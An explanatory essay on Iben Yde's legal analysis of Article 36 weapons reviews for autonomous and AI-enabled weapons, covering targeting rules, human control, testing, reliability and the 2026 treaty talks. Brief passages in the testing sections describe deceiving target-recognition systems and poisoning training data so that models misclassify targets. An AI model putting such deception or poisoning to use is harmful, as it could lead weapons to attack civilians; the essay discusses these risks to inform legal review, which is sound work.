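# Iben Yde on legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons under Article 36

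## Article 36, autonomous weapons and Yde's work on them

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a rule of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. It requires every state bound by the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty arises when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Lawyers call the assessment an Article 36 review, or weapons review. The state must check the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds it, so two states can properly reach different answers about the same weapon if only one state has joined a relevant treaty.

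Iben Yde, a Danish scholar of international law and former military legal adviser, has examined what this duty requires when a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. Her most detailed work on this is *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger* ("Autonomous weapon systems in Danish weapons reviews", 2021), a peer-reviewed report in Danish with an English abstract. Djøf Forlag published it with the Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen.

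### A duty that each state carries out for itself

Most of Protocol I applies only once an international armed conflict exists, but Article 36 also binds states in peacetime. The text does not say this outright. Yde infers it because the duty covers all development and acquisition of weapons, which very often happen in peacetime. Reviewing weapons in peacetime fits the article's purpose, which is to prevent or limit the use of an unlawful weapon before any war in which a state might want it.

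Article 36 began as a compromise over who should monitor new weapons. States have restricted particular weapons by treaty since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and Yde counts 15 types of weapon under specific rules, among them chemical weapons, biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, adds principles that prohibit any type of weapon that has certain effects. Nothing connected these rules to a state's decisions about what to develop and buy. At the Geneva negotiations that ended in 1977, states agreed on some general limits to the choice of weapons but would not accept an international body to monitor new ones, although some thought the rules were unlikely to work without one. Article 36 instead left each state to review its own weapons.

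Article 36 gives no outside body the power to intervene in the weapons that states develop, acquire or use. The quality of a review therefore depends on the procedure, expertise and evidence of the state that conducts it. Denmark joined the Protocol in 1982, as its 19th party, but did not set a formal framework for its reviews until 2018.

It is less clear whether states outside the Protocol owe the same duty. Yde's English abstract grounds weapons reviews in both Article 36 and customary international law, and the University of Copenhagen's English summary, *Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons systems in Danish weapons reviews*, repeats the wording. In a footnote to the report, however, she calls the customary status of the duty unsettled, because the views of states remain unclear and scholars disagree. She does find general agreement that the customary principles on weapons imply a narrower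 duty to make sure that a state's new weapons do not breach those principles. The abstract may mean only this narrower duty, but the footnote is the safer statement of the law. The question makes little difference to Denmark, which is bound by the treaty anyway, but it matters a good deal for the United States and Israel, which use increasingly autonomous weapons and have not ratified the Protocol.

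### From the doctorate to the 2021 report

Yde, born in 1981, earned her doctorate at Aarhus University with a 2016 dissertation on the legal implications of weapons with "autonomous attack capabilities". At the time, she was a military legal adviser at Defence Command Denmark. By 2019 she was an assistant professor at the Royal Danish Defence College, and she later led its Center for Operational International Law, which has the main responsibility for the legal training of Danish military personnel. According to a biography from Røde Kors, the Danish Red Cross, she took part in three international missions and represented Denmark in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. After the Defence College, she moved to Rethink Advisory, where she advised public and private clients on the responsible use of artificial intelligence, particularly in the military and security sectors.

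The dissertation appeared during a public campaign against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control argued that the weapons were already illegal, partly because humans must control the selection of targets, and that letting a machine decide to kill offended human dignity. Yde disagreed with several of their legal conclusions. In Aarhus BSS's *Researcher: War robots are not illegal*, an article about the dissertation, she accepted that there were valid moral and political arguments against the weapons but found no legal basis for declaring the whole category illegal. However, she said that the technology of the time could not meet the rules on selecting and engaging targets. She concluded that using the weapons would be unlawful in a number of situations, so they had to remain under human control.

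The rules she had in mind are the targeting rules, which govern attacks in armed conflict:

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker must expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
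- Precautions are the steps that those who plan and carry out an attack must take to spare civilians, such as calling it off when the target turns out not to be a lawful one.

Article 36 requires a state to look for prohibitions that apply in "some" circumstances as well as in all, so a review must cover weapons that are lawful in themselves but unlawful in many uses. Yde makes the same point in the 2021 report, where she says that a review is meant to determine whether using a weapon would conflict with the state's obligations, and that the legality of the weapon in itself is only part of that.

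The debate shifted between the dissertation and the report. In *Den analoge folkeret udfordres af digital cyberkrig*, a short article in the Danish journal *Udenrigs*, Schack and Yde (2019) described it as moving from whether autonomous weapons are legal, which they thought a rather fruitless question, to human control. They saw general agreement that any use of such weapons must preserve the necessary degree of human control, but none on what "meaningful" control consists of. They thought the main reason was probably the technology's growing complexity, together with a general lack of understanding of the operational context in which armed forces use it. They saw the central challenge for the law of war itself as its drafters' presumption that a person controls every weapon.

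### Two measures of autonomy

In the legal debate, an autonomous weapon system most commonly means a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Denmark had no official definition in 2021, and Yde does not try to give a precise technical one. A treaty that bans or restricts a class of weapons has to define that class exactly, but Article 36 covers all new weapons, so a reviewer can start without first settling whether a system counts as autonomous.

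The definition depends only on whether a system selects and attacks targets by itself. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for a person to choose the target is not an autonomous weapon system in this sense. A system that selects and attacks targets by itself still counts as one even if people programmed it and switched it on.

The definition covers very different machines, which Yde sorts by two measures. The first is the human's role in the decision to attack. Military writers call a person "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they supervise and can stop or change the operation, and "out of the loop" if the system runs without any human involvement after activation. The second measure is the complexity of the machine's decision process, which ranges from devices that react mechanically to a single input to systems that adapt to unforeseen situations and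 work out for themselves how to reach a goal.

Yde follows the computer scientist Noel Sharkey in treating autonomy as an advanced form of automation, with no sharp boundary between the two. She also repeats his caution about describing machines in words for human thought. When engineers say that a machine "understands" a commander's intent, they mean that it can process a desired end state, such as control of the air over a defined area, that people have formulated and translated into code.

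A landmine is completely autonomous by the first measure, yet its decision process is trivial. It detonates when a certain pressure, such as that of an armoured vehicle, acts on it, and no human takes part in choosing the victim. The Phalanx, an automated gun for close-range defence against missiles and surface vessels, has more options. Its software must classify incoming objects as threats or harmless, using parameters such as speed and angle of approach. But it follows fixed rules of the form "if a, then b", so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output.

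A reviewer can learn little about how complex a weapon is, or about the risks of using it, from the fact that no human intervenes after activation. Yde argues that assessing these requires studying the decision process. As a rule of thumb, she expects a weapon to be more problematic the more autonomy it has overall, though no degree of autonomy automatically makes a weapon unlawful.

The Aarhus BSS article on her doctorate lists missile defence systems among the weapons the dissertation deals with, but describes the weapons in use at the time as "not yet autonomous". Under the two measures, these statements can both be right if a system attacks without human intervention but follows a simple script. In 2021 Yde still placed even the most advanced systems in service low on the scale of complexity and thought "automated" described them more accurately. She expected that judgement to become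 outdated.

### Rule-based AI and machine learning

She thought artificial intelligence would make it outdated. She distinguishes two types. In rule-based AI, programmers write down how the system should act in each situation. Her example is route planning. The method works less well as the task grows more complicated, because a changing environment requires ever more rules and exceptions, and the programmers still cannot be sure they have thought of everything.

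In machine learning, developers give an algorithm data and a desired output, and the algorithm works out how to get from one to the other. To build a system that recognises targets, they might train it on many images, each labelled with what it shows, until it can classify new images correctly. Too few images, or blurred ones, produce a poor classifier. Even a good classifier may repeatedly identify a tank correctly without anyone knowing which features of the image it relies on, and this matters for the law.

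According to Yde, this difference matters most for weapons reviews. A person with access to the code can read the rules of a rule-based system, and such a system is relatively predictable. With machine learning, an observer can see the input and output but not how the system gets from one to the other, which is why it is often called a "black box". This opacity also makes such systems hard to test. Yde's contrast needs some qualification. She notes herself that, according to some experts, a system's actions may be hard to explain because many components interact, rather than because its workings are hidden. Readable rules also help only a reviewer who is allowed to read them, and a state buying from a foreign manufacturer may not be.

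Real systems are likely to combine machine learning with written rules. Yde suggests using machine learning to recognise objects and written rules to govern what the weapon may do about them. If the rules permit attacks only on tanks, a lawyer can read and approve them, but whether the weapon complies with the principle of distinction will depend on the machine-learning component, which identifies objects as tanks. Yde also sees possible benefits in machine learning. Under the right conditions, algorithms that process far more data than a person can, and faster, could make weapons more precise and estimates of civilian harm more accurate, and so reduce civilian losses.

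### The missing treaty

Yde's case for the importance of reviews starts from the fact that, in 2021, no treaty specifically restricted autonomous weapons. The customary principles still applied to them, since the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that these principles cover weapons of every kind, past, present and future. But as long as there is no specific treaty, she writes, many regard the duty of review as the best available means of keeping unlawful autonomous weapons off the battlefield. Schack and Yde had judged in 2019 that new regulation was not close, because states showed little willingness to compromise.

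Events have borne them out so far. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Its expert group has made some progress. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target", which is close to Yde's definition. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a UN transcript. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding.

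Supporters of a treaty wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle that question. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a draft mandate for negotiations on a protocol, to be completed by 2028. Six days later, on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took the vote as a sign of broad support for international controls.

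The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the drafting through the last night. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument", and by 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the expert group is to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

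About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The split stems from a legal disagreement. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, but most participating governments answered that it was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was more hopeful than the campaigners, telling AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

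Yde's premise therefore still holds in December 2026, and it will probably hold for some years, because states would have to adopt a binding text by consensus and then ratify it individually. The premise needs careful wording, because although no treaty restricts weapons for being autonomous, treaties do restrict some devices that meet the definition, including anti-personnel mines, which are on her own list of specifically regulated weapons. Reviews would still be needed under a new protocol. Article 36 requires a state to test new weapons against every rule that binds it, so a state that joined the protocol would have to add the protocol's terms to its reviews.

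## What a review must cover and which legal questions it must ask

Reviewers have to establish what they are reviewing before they can ask whether using it would be lawful. Yde takes her definitions from the review circular, the 2018 ministerial order that sets the formal framework for Danish reviews. A weapon is something designed to kill, destroy, wound or otherwise put people or equipment out of action. A weapon system also includes the components the weapon needs to work. For an artillery piece, these are the ammunition, the sensors, and the fire-control and command systems. Means of warfare are things other than weapons that can directly affect a force's own offensive or defensive capacity.

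Reviewers must also establish the weapon's normal intended use, meaning the targets, surroundings and manner of use for which the state is acquiring it. They assess the weapon based on that use and need not consider every way someone might misuse it.

### Software, networks and operators

The definition of means of warfare includes software that armed forces use to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, or to identify or rank possible targets. These programs are not weapons, because they are not designed to destroy things, but they directly affect what a force attacks. Yde therefore thinks they need a review even when they are not built into a weapon.

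Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches the same conclusion with newer examples. In its war with Hamas, Israel has used the Lavender system to mark suspected militants as potential targets and the Gospel system to identify buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan still classes both systems as means of warfare because they help to determine what Israel attacks. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate is not a means of warfare.

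Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a report on the Danish armed forces, find no global consensus that Article 36 covers decision-support software. They discuss the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's case for including it, and reply that ordinary procurement, with its extensive testing and validation, could deal with many of her concerns. They concede that software which skips a formal review may get less scrutiny under humanitarian law. This seems a large concession, because a procurement test shows whether software does what the buyer ordered, and a buyer can order something unlawful. Yde's view that Article 36 covers such software also has firm support in Denmark, because the circular's definition depends on how an item affects a force's capacity, not on who makes the final decision.

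Networks make it harder to say where a weapon system ends. A weapon might identify targets by comparing its own sensor data with satellite photographs and radar images from outside databases. Yde sees a case for counting the databases as part of the system if the weapon cannot work as intended without them. A communications link that is useful but not essential would be a separate means of warfare. She would still test everything together, because testing the parts separately would show little about how the combination performs.

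Buchan asks instead whether a component is an integral part of the weapon. In Israel's Iron Dome air defence, identifying an incoming rocket and intercepting it form one continuous process, so Buchan treats the whole as a single weapon system. Buchan admits that where the boundary lies may make little practical difference, because anything outside it will probably need a review as a means of warfare anyway. The boundary matters more in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

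Yde also suggests testing the operator and the machine as a team. She acknowledges the objection that the legality of using a weapon is a separate question from a particular soldier's ability to handle it, and that armed forces already train and certify operators. But this training may not address international law separately. A joint test could show whether one person can supervise several drones at once, or can change a weapon's programming in time after activating it. She leaves open whether the review must include such tests.

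Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, supports her suggestion. Trabucco and Larsen cite an old experiment, from 1999, in which pilots in cockpit simulators often trusted faulty recommendations over their own judgement. They add that in other research pilots did badly by ignoring a system's advice. Both mistakes arise from how a person and a machine work together, so testing the machine alone would not reveal them.

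### Why the targeting rules belong in the review

Reviewers traditionally start with the treaties on particular weapons and then turn to three customary principles. The first two forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weapons that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Both concern what happens at the target, so they apply mainly to bombs, missiles and ammunition. The third forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Yde expects the third to matter most for autonomous weapons, because it concerns precision and the recognition of lawful targets.

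It is a low bar, though. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if its characteristics mean that nobody could ever use it in line with the principle of distinction. A drone that recognises tanks in open desert but confuses them with lorries in a town would pass. Yde's central argument is that reviewers of autonomous weapons have to go further:

1. A review must apply every rule that binds the state and bears on the attack functions that the weapon is designed to perform.
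2. An autonomous weapon performs functions that people used to perform, above all the selection of targets.
3. The targeting rules (distinction, proportionality and precautions) govern those functions.
4. The review of an autonomous weapon must therefore apply the targeting rules as well as the traditional weapons rules.

Article 36 supports including the targeting rules in a review, because reviewers must check a weapon against the Protocol, which contains those rules. Reviewers could leave them out in the past because the soldier chose whom to shoot with a rifle, so the targeting rules applied to the soldier.

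How much of targeting law a review must cover depends on what the weapon does. A weapon that only has to recognise a set of targets people have already approved does not need to assess whether they are lawful, but one that finds and attacks targets nobody has approved does. If a weapon is designed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, reviewers must test whether it can do so in the circumstances it is intended for. Yde applies the same reasoning to software that supplies the analysis for a human decision, so reviewers must check that its recommendations are good enough.

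Legal duties bind states and people, so saying that a weapon "complies" with these rules is shorthand. Reviewers need to determine whether the people using the weapon could meet their duties while leaving these functions to it.

Recent work mostly supports a similar view. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), write that the targeting rules may become relevant when states review military AI. They favour identifying which of a system's functions international law regulates, then checking that the system can perform them lawfully. Buchan is more cautious, because compliance with the targeting rules depends on context and commanders usually know the battlefield better than reviewers do. But Buchan still thinks reviewers should examine whether a weapon makes compliance harder and, if it does, attach conditions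 to their approval. When a weapon's weaknesses are known, Buchan and Yde differ little in practice, since both would restrict its use.

### Whether reviewers can assess precautions in advance

Farrant and Ford, whose 2017 article on reviewing autonomous weapons Yde cites often, object to including precautions, one part of the targeting rules, in the review. What a commander can feasibly do to spare civilians depends heavily on the circumstances of each attack, such as the time of day, the available intelligence and the other weapons at hand. They therefore consider precautions a matter for the commander and the legal adviser who plan the attack, and argue that reviewers neither can nor should assess them.

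Yde accepts most of this. Her reply concerns the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can know in advance whether an attack will need cancelling, but reviewers can check whether an operator could cancel it. The weapon might have an off switch, or a datalink through which the operator can send new information, though a datalink is useless whenever the weapon is offline. Reviewers can also examine the settings relevant to the duty to verify targets, such as how certain an identification must be, how many sources must confirm it and how cautiously the software estimates civilian harm.

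This seems right, and it narrows the objection without refuting it. A working off switch does not show that anyone will take adequate precautions, but without one, some precautions may be impossible however carefully the commander plans. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in *International Law Studies*, presents a stronger version of the view. It argues that the required analysis must also cover decisions made by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, and that a rigorous weapons review is key to determining whether such systems can meet the requirements.

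### Machine judgement since 2021

Yde doubted that the systems of 2021 could meet the targeting rules unaided in most situations. She thought objects would be easier to identify as lawful targets than people, because a tank is military by nature and usually looks military, while judging a person often means interpreting behaviour, particularly when fighters wear no uniform. Proportionality seemed harder still, because there is no accepted standard for tolerable civilian losses and no formula for military advantage. But she warned that the debate relied on guesses about future technology, and that a breakthrough in AI could make these doubts obsolete.

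Armed forces have since handed over more of this work. Trabucco and Larsen describe the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that uses machine learning to recognise targets and can navigate by sight when the enemy jams GPS. They cite reports that Ukraine has used it in fully autonomous mode. Lavender marks individual people as suspected militants, which goes beyond recognising objects, but humans still decide whether to attack them.

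These examples show that machines can take part in choosing targets. They are weaker evidence that machines do it well, because an army's decision to use a system shows only that the army accepts the error rate, whatever it is. Buchan also thinks that a good test record may not settle the question. If no one can explain technically why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians so successfully, its compliance may be due more to luck than to judgement, and it may behave unpredictably in surroundings that its training data did not cover.

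Yde's doubt about proportionality is only partly about the technology, since a better classifier would not settle how many civilian deaths are excessive. The one solution she sees is for a state to set acceptable losses for particular targets in advance and program them in, but then people have made the judgement and the machine applies it. But human commanders have no formula either, and the law accepts their reasonable judgement. If a machine's assessments consistently matched those of careful commanders, it would be hard to reject them just because no formula exists.

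### Predictability and human control

In this debate, predictability means how well someone can foresee a system's actions and their consequences in a given situation. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable partly because they respond to surroundings that the operator does not know in detail when activating the weapon. Machine learning adds to this unpredictability because it is opaque.

Although no targeting rule expressly requires a weapon to be predictable, Yde argues that the rules limit how much uncertainty is acceptable. She finds this limit in three duties. An attacker must presume civilian status when in doubt about whether a person is a civilian or whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object for military purposes. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and the expected civilian harm. They must also make these judgements in good faith and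 with due care, based on the information available at the time. These are duties of effort, so an attack that goes wrong is not unlawful for that reason alone. But an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has little basis for believing that it will attack only lawful targets.

Yde concludes that operators should use an autonomous weapon only once they know it well enough to feel convinced that it can identify and attack lawful targets with sufficient certainty in the circumstances. Taken literally, "feel convinced" is too weak, because an overconfident operator could satisfy it. Trabucco and Larsen quote a more objective standard for proportionality from the *Galić* case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, based on what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. Yde's requirement of due care probably implies something similar.

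Human control can reduce the uncertainty. Yde adopts a division into three forms from a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross:

- Control over the weapon's parameters of use limits the types of target, the area and the time for which the weapon is active. A weapon that searches a small area for ten minutes will meet fewer surprises than one that searches a province for a day.
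- Control over the environment keeps the weapon away from places where mistakes are likely or costly, such as towns.
- Control through human-machine interaction keeps a person in or on the loop during the attack.

The first two forms work before the attack, so they cannot account for every later change. Yde gives the example of a building that insurgents use as a headquarters when the attack is planned but abandon before it takes place. The building may no longer be a lawful target, and a person or a system has to detect the change. She therefore expects most uses to need some human control throughout the attack.

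According to the Red Cross conditions that Yde cites, a person at the controls needs an adequate view of the situation, enough time to think and act, and a technical means of intervening. Tests may reveal that decisions come too fast for anyone to assess the data behind them, or that the interface hides information the operator needs. Trabucco and Larsen report that Gospel can generate 200 targets in 10 days, while 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days to produce as many. They worry that this volume could overwhelm the people who verify the targets.

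Although reviewers cannot decide how much control every future attack will need, they can identify the general need and test the mechanisms meant to meet it. These include off switches, datalinks, "reachback" functions that make the weapon request permission in specified situations, and fail-safes that make it react harmlessly to certain faults.

### Operational risks and responsibility

Yde also wants reviewers to examine operational risks, such as hacking and deception by the enemy. The Danish circular requires the documentation to describe the risks of normal intended use. It is less clear whether Article 36 requires this, but she thinks reviewers should evaluate the most prominent risks either way, because these risks can affect whether a weapon can be used within the targeting rules.

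Some kinds of deception matter more for the law than others. Yde's example is an enemy who camouflages military vehicles so that a machine-learning system cannot recognise them. If the weapon then fails to attack, it is less useful but harms no civilians. Buchan gives a more serious example, in which someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport.

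Article 36 does not require reviewers to determine who would be responsible for an unlawful attack, but Yde thinks they should consider it in some cases. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody legally accountable, partly because it would be hard to prove that any person intended the crime. Yde regards the existing accountability mechanisms as imperfect, but points out that, besides criminal liability, states can be responsible for violations and manufacturers can be liable for defective products. If a system's complexity would make it hard to assign responsibility, reviewers can point this out and propose guidelines on who is responsible for what.

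### The seven questions applied to a drone

Yde turns these criteria into a checklist of seven questions. For example, suppose a state wants to buy a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them with a single explosive warhead. A machine-learning system identifies the vehicles, and nobody has to approve the attack, but an operator can watch through a video link and abort it. The drone's normal intended use is against enemy armour in farmland, including near villages.

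1. *Do any rules on specific weapons prohibit or restrict it?* No treaty restricts the drone for being autonomous, and a single conventional warhead probably raises no problem. If the manufacturer offered a version that scattered small bomblets, the reviewers would have to check the rules on cluster munitions.

2. *Can its users direct it at specific military objectives in normal intended use?* Probably, if it can tell armoured vehicles from tractors and lorries in farmland. If it cannot, the review may end here.

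3. *Would the warhead cause superfluous injury, unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting and widespread environmental damage?* An ordinary anti-armour warhead is unlikely to do so. Autonomy makes no difference to the answer.

4. *Can it meet the targeting rules reliably enough when it selects targets itself?* This is where the village matters. The drone may correctly identify an armoured vehicle that is an ambulance, or one whose crew is surrendering. It may also find a lawful target parked beside a house full of people. Recognising the tank does not answer whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. The state could forbid attacks within a set distance of buildings, or require a person to assess them. How reliable the drone must be, and how to test it, are further questions.

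5. *Does it allow the right kind and amount of human control?* The reviewers should test whether an operator who sees a family approach the tank has time to abort. If hills or jamming can break the video link, the drone should call off the attack when it loses contact. The interface must also show the surroundings and not just a close-up of the target.

6. *Do any operational risks threaten lawful use?* The enemy might jam the link, or drive its tanks into the village once it learns that the drone avoids buildings. The second tactic would protect the tanks, but it would not make the drone unlawful. A disguise that made the drone mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle would be a much greater concern.

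7. *Does responsibility need clarifying?* One officer may set the search area, another may launch the drone and a third may watch the video. The instructions should make clear which of them must check for civilians and who has the duty to abort.

The reviewers would probably approve the drone with conditions: armoured vehicles only, a short search time, a minimum distance from buildings and a working video link. If the state wanted to use the drone inside the village, they might require a person to approve every attack, or rule out that use.

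## Testing, reliability and systems that change after fielding

Reviewers can answer these seven questions only if they know how the weapon behaves. For a simple weapon, they may learn most of what they need from the technical specification. Yde expects specifications to be less informative as weapons become more complex, and she regards testing as perhaps the most important challenge for future reviews. Even with the full code of a machine-learning system, reviewers can learn little about what it will do. She cites the legal scholar J.G. Hughes, who compares reading such code to a brain autopsy, which would expose millions of neurons but none of the person's memories.

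### Testing in place of explanation

Some experts doubt that states can properly review such a system. In a 2019 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Netta Goussac argued that uncertainty about how a weapon will perform in the field undermines its review, because a reviewer who cannot foresee what the weapon will do cannot determine whether the law would prohibit its use. She also thought it difficult, if not impossible, to assess a system's reliability if nobody can explain how it gets from an input to an output.

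Yde argues that testing can supply the knowledge reviewers lack when a system is opaque. As long as trials show how the system acts in different situations, she sees little legal basis for saying that opacity makes an adequate review impossible. Opacity does raise the demands on the trials, because reviewers have little other evidence.

Yde seems to be right about the law. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be unlawful, which it can sometimes do without knowing why the weapon behaves as it does. But Goussac had anticipated part of this reply in her ICRC post, where she wrote that traditional testing would not suit these weapons, partly because they interact with a changing environment that "cannot be simulated in advance of use".

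Yde's reply therefore holds only to the extent that the trials resemble combat. She largely accepts this limit, claiming only that testing rebuts the concern "to some extent" (in translation) and calling the value of unrealistic trials doubtful. Goussac wanted new testing standards and did not conclude that reviews were pointless. The remaining issue between them is how much of combat a trial can reproduce.

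A trial shows how a system handled the inputs it received. To predict how it will handle other inputs, reviewers have to assume that it will treat similar scenes in similar ways. Machine-learning systems usually have no readable rules that reviewers can use to check this assumption. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts imagined at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous targeting systems no longer recognised them as military objectives. Trials using only bare tanks would not have revealed this weakness, however many were run.

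Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, describe a more dangerous case, in which a model trained on manipulated data misclassifies targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. More trials of the same kind would not help, and reviewers would also need to know where the training data came from.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a stricter view. It describes weapons whose functioning is opaque, for example because machine learning lets them change after activation, as potentially indiscriminate by nature. It also calls for a treaty prohibiting weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. If explanation is a separate requirement, an opaque weapon would fail it even with good test results.

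Yde's position seems stronger under existing law. The rule on indiscriminate weapons concerns whether users can direct a weapon at a military objective, and trials can provide evidence of that. Her position is weaker for a weapon that keeps changing, because the trials were done on an earlier version.

### Simulated and physical trials

With computer simulation, testers can run a very large number of trials at low cost, and several experts whom Yde cites expect it to play a major part in testing. Following Hughes, she doubts that simulation alone can show how a system will perform in the real world. She would add other trials, ideally in real surroundings.

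In either case, the trials should reproduce the conditions of normal intended use as closely as possible. For a weapon that recognises armoured vehicles, those conditions would probably include smoke, damaged vehicles, civilian traffic and an enemy trying to deceive it.

Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), describe simulations that replicate reality as particularly complex for both cyber weapons and AI. Physical trials are also limited, because testers cannot release a live weapon among real civilians to see whom it attacks. Each simulated run costs little, but the facilities for either kind of trial are expensive to set up, which is one reason Yde wants states to share them and work with manufacturers.

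Yde disagrees with Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, about what to test. By her account, Boulanin calls for separate checks of the software and the hardware, followed by a test of the complete system. Yde agrees that both parts must work, but argues that the legal question depends on how the complete system performs. She sees no requirement to review the hardware and software separately, as long as the trials include every relevant component.

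Boulanin and Yde disagree less than they seem to, because Boulanin describes how to test a weapon and Yde describes what the law requires. Testing the whole system is essential either way, since software that classifies sharp images perfectly may fail when the camera shakes in flight. But checking parts separately helps engineers find which one caused a failure, and it could save time later if an update changes only the software.

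### What 300 successful trials show

Yde sets no minimum number of trials. Her rule of thumb is to run enough to give an accurate picture of the system, and she warns that no number of trials can prove that it will always work correctly. The following calculation adds to her argument and does not come from the literature.

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 4.9%, so the trials rule out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. They do not rule out a rate slightly below 1%, at which the weapon would still make about ten errors in 1,000 attacks. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to lower the limit to 0.1%.

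The result holds only for the conditions tested. If the 300 trials are split equally among ten kinds of surroundings, only 30 take place in villages, and 30 trials without an error are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10% there. The trials must also be independent. Testing on one simulated street 300 times with small variations provides much less information than testing on 300 different streets.

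### How much reliability is enough

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works without failures or unintended effects in its normal intended use. It differs from predictability, because a system that always fails in fog is predictable but unreliable.

International law sets no minimum figure for reliability, and no single figure could suit every weapon. Yde cites Farrant and Ford for the general agreement that no system is 100% reliable, and concludes that the law cannot require an autonomous weapon to make zero errors. She suggests comparing the new system with an alternative, such as the weapon it would replace. If the new system is much worse than the alternative at recognising particular military targets in similar situations, a state would struggle to argue that it is reliable enough.

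Reviewers should count only the errors that affect lawful use. Two systems could each make 20 errors in 1,000 trials, one by overlooking 20 tanks and the other by attacking 20 tractors. Their success rates would be the same, but overlooking tanks only makes a system less useful, while attacking tractors endangers civilians.

Comparing a new weapon with its predecessor sets a low standard if the predecessor was poor. The old weapon may also have relied on a soldier to choose the target, in which case the new one should be compared with the old weapon and the soldier together. Error rates for soldiers' judgement in combat may be hard to obtain.

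Yde adjusts the reliability standard to the circumstances. The more serious the consequences of an error, the fewer errors are acceptable, so she would require higher reliability from weapons used against people than from those used against objects. She would accept somewhat lower reliability if a human supervises the weapon and can take over, because, as the writer Paul Scharre puts it, the person acts as a natural fail-safe. Automation bias could weaken this fail-safe, so supervision justifies a lower standard for the machine only if trials show that the supervisor catches its mistakes.

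She also thinks a sufficiently important military advantage could justify lower reliability. Her examples are a weapon that can operate behind enemy lines without risking the attacker's troops, and one that can attack where communications are poor.

This is the least convincing part of her account. The proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but the ban on directing attacks at civilians allows no such weighing. The safety of the attacker's troops may affect which precautions are feasible, so a state could perhaps defend a weapon that lands further from a lawful target than its predecessor. It would have much more trouble defending one that mistakes more civilians for fighters.

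Yde's final standard is reasonableness, which requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors in good faith. It is flexible enough to fit very different weapons, but two careful states could get the same test results for the same system and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough.

### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, so a change to a weapon already in service requires another review only if it makes the weapon new again. The Danish review circular covers newly developed weapons, existing weapons that the Danish armed forces have not previously acquired or used, and modifications that could affect a weapon's design purpose, which is the specific purpose for which it was developed.

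The circular does not explain when a modification could have this effect, so Yde turns to other authorities. In the ICRC's guide to reviews, the test is whether the modification really changes how the weapon functions. W.H. Boothby, a writer on weapons law, limits the test to changes in "combat performance". Cosmetic improvements or better materials would hardly require a new review, but a new method of finding targets almost certainly would.

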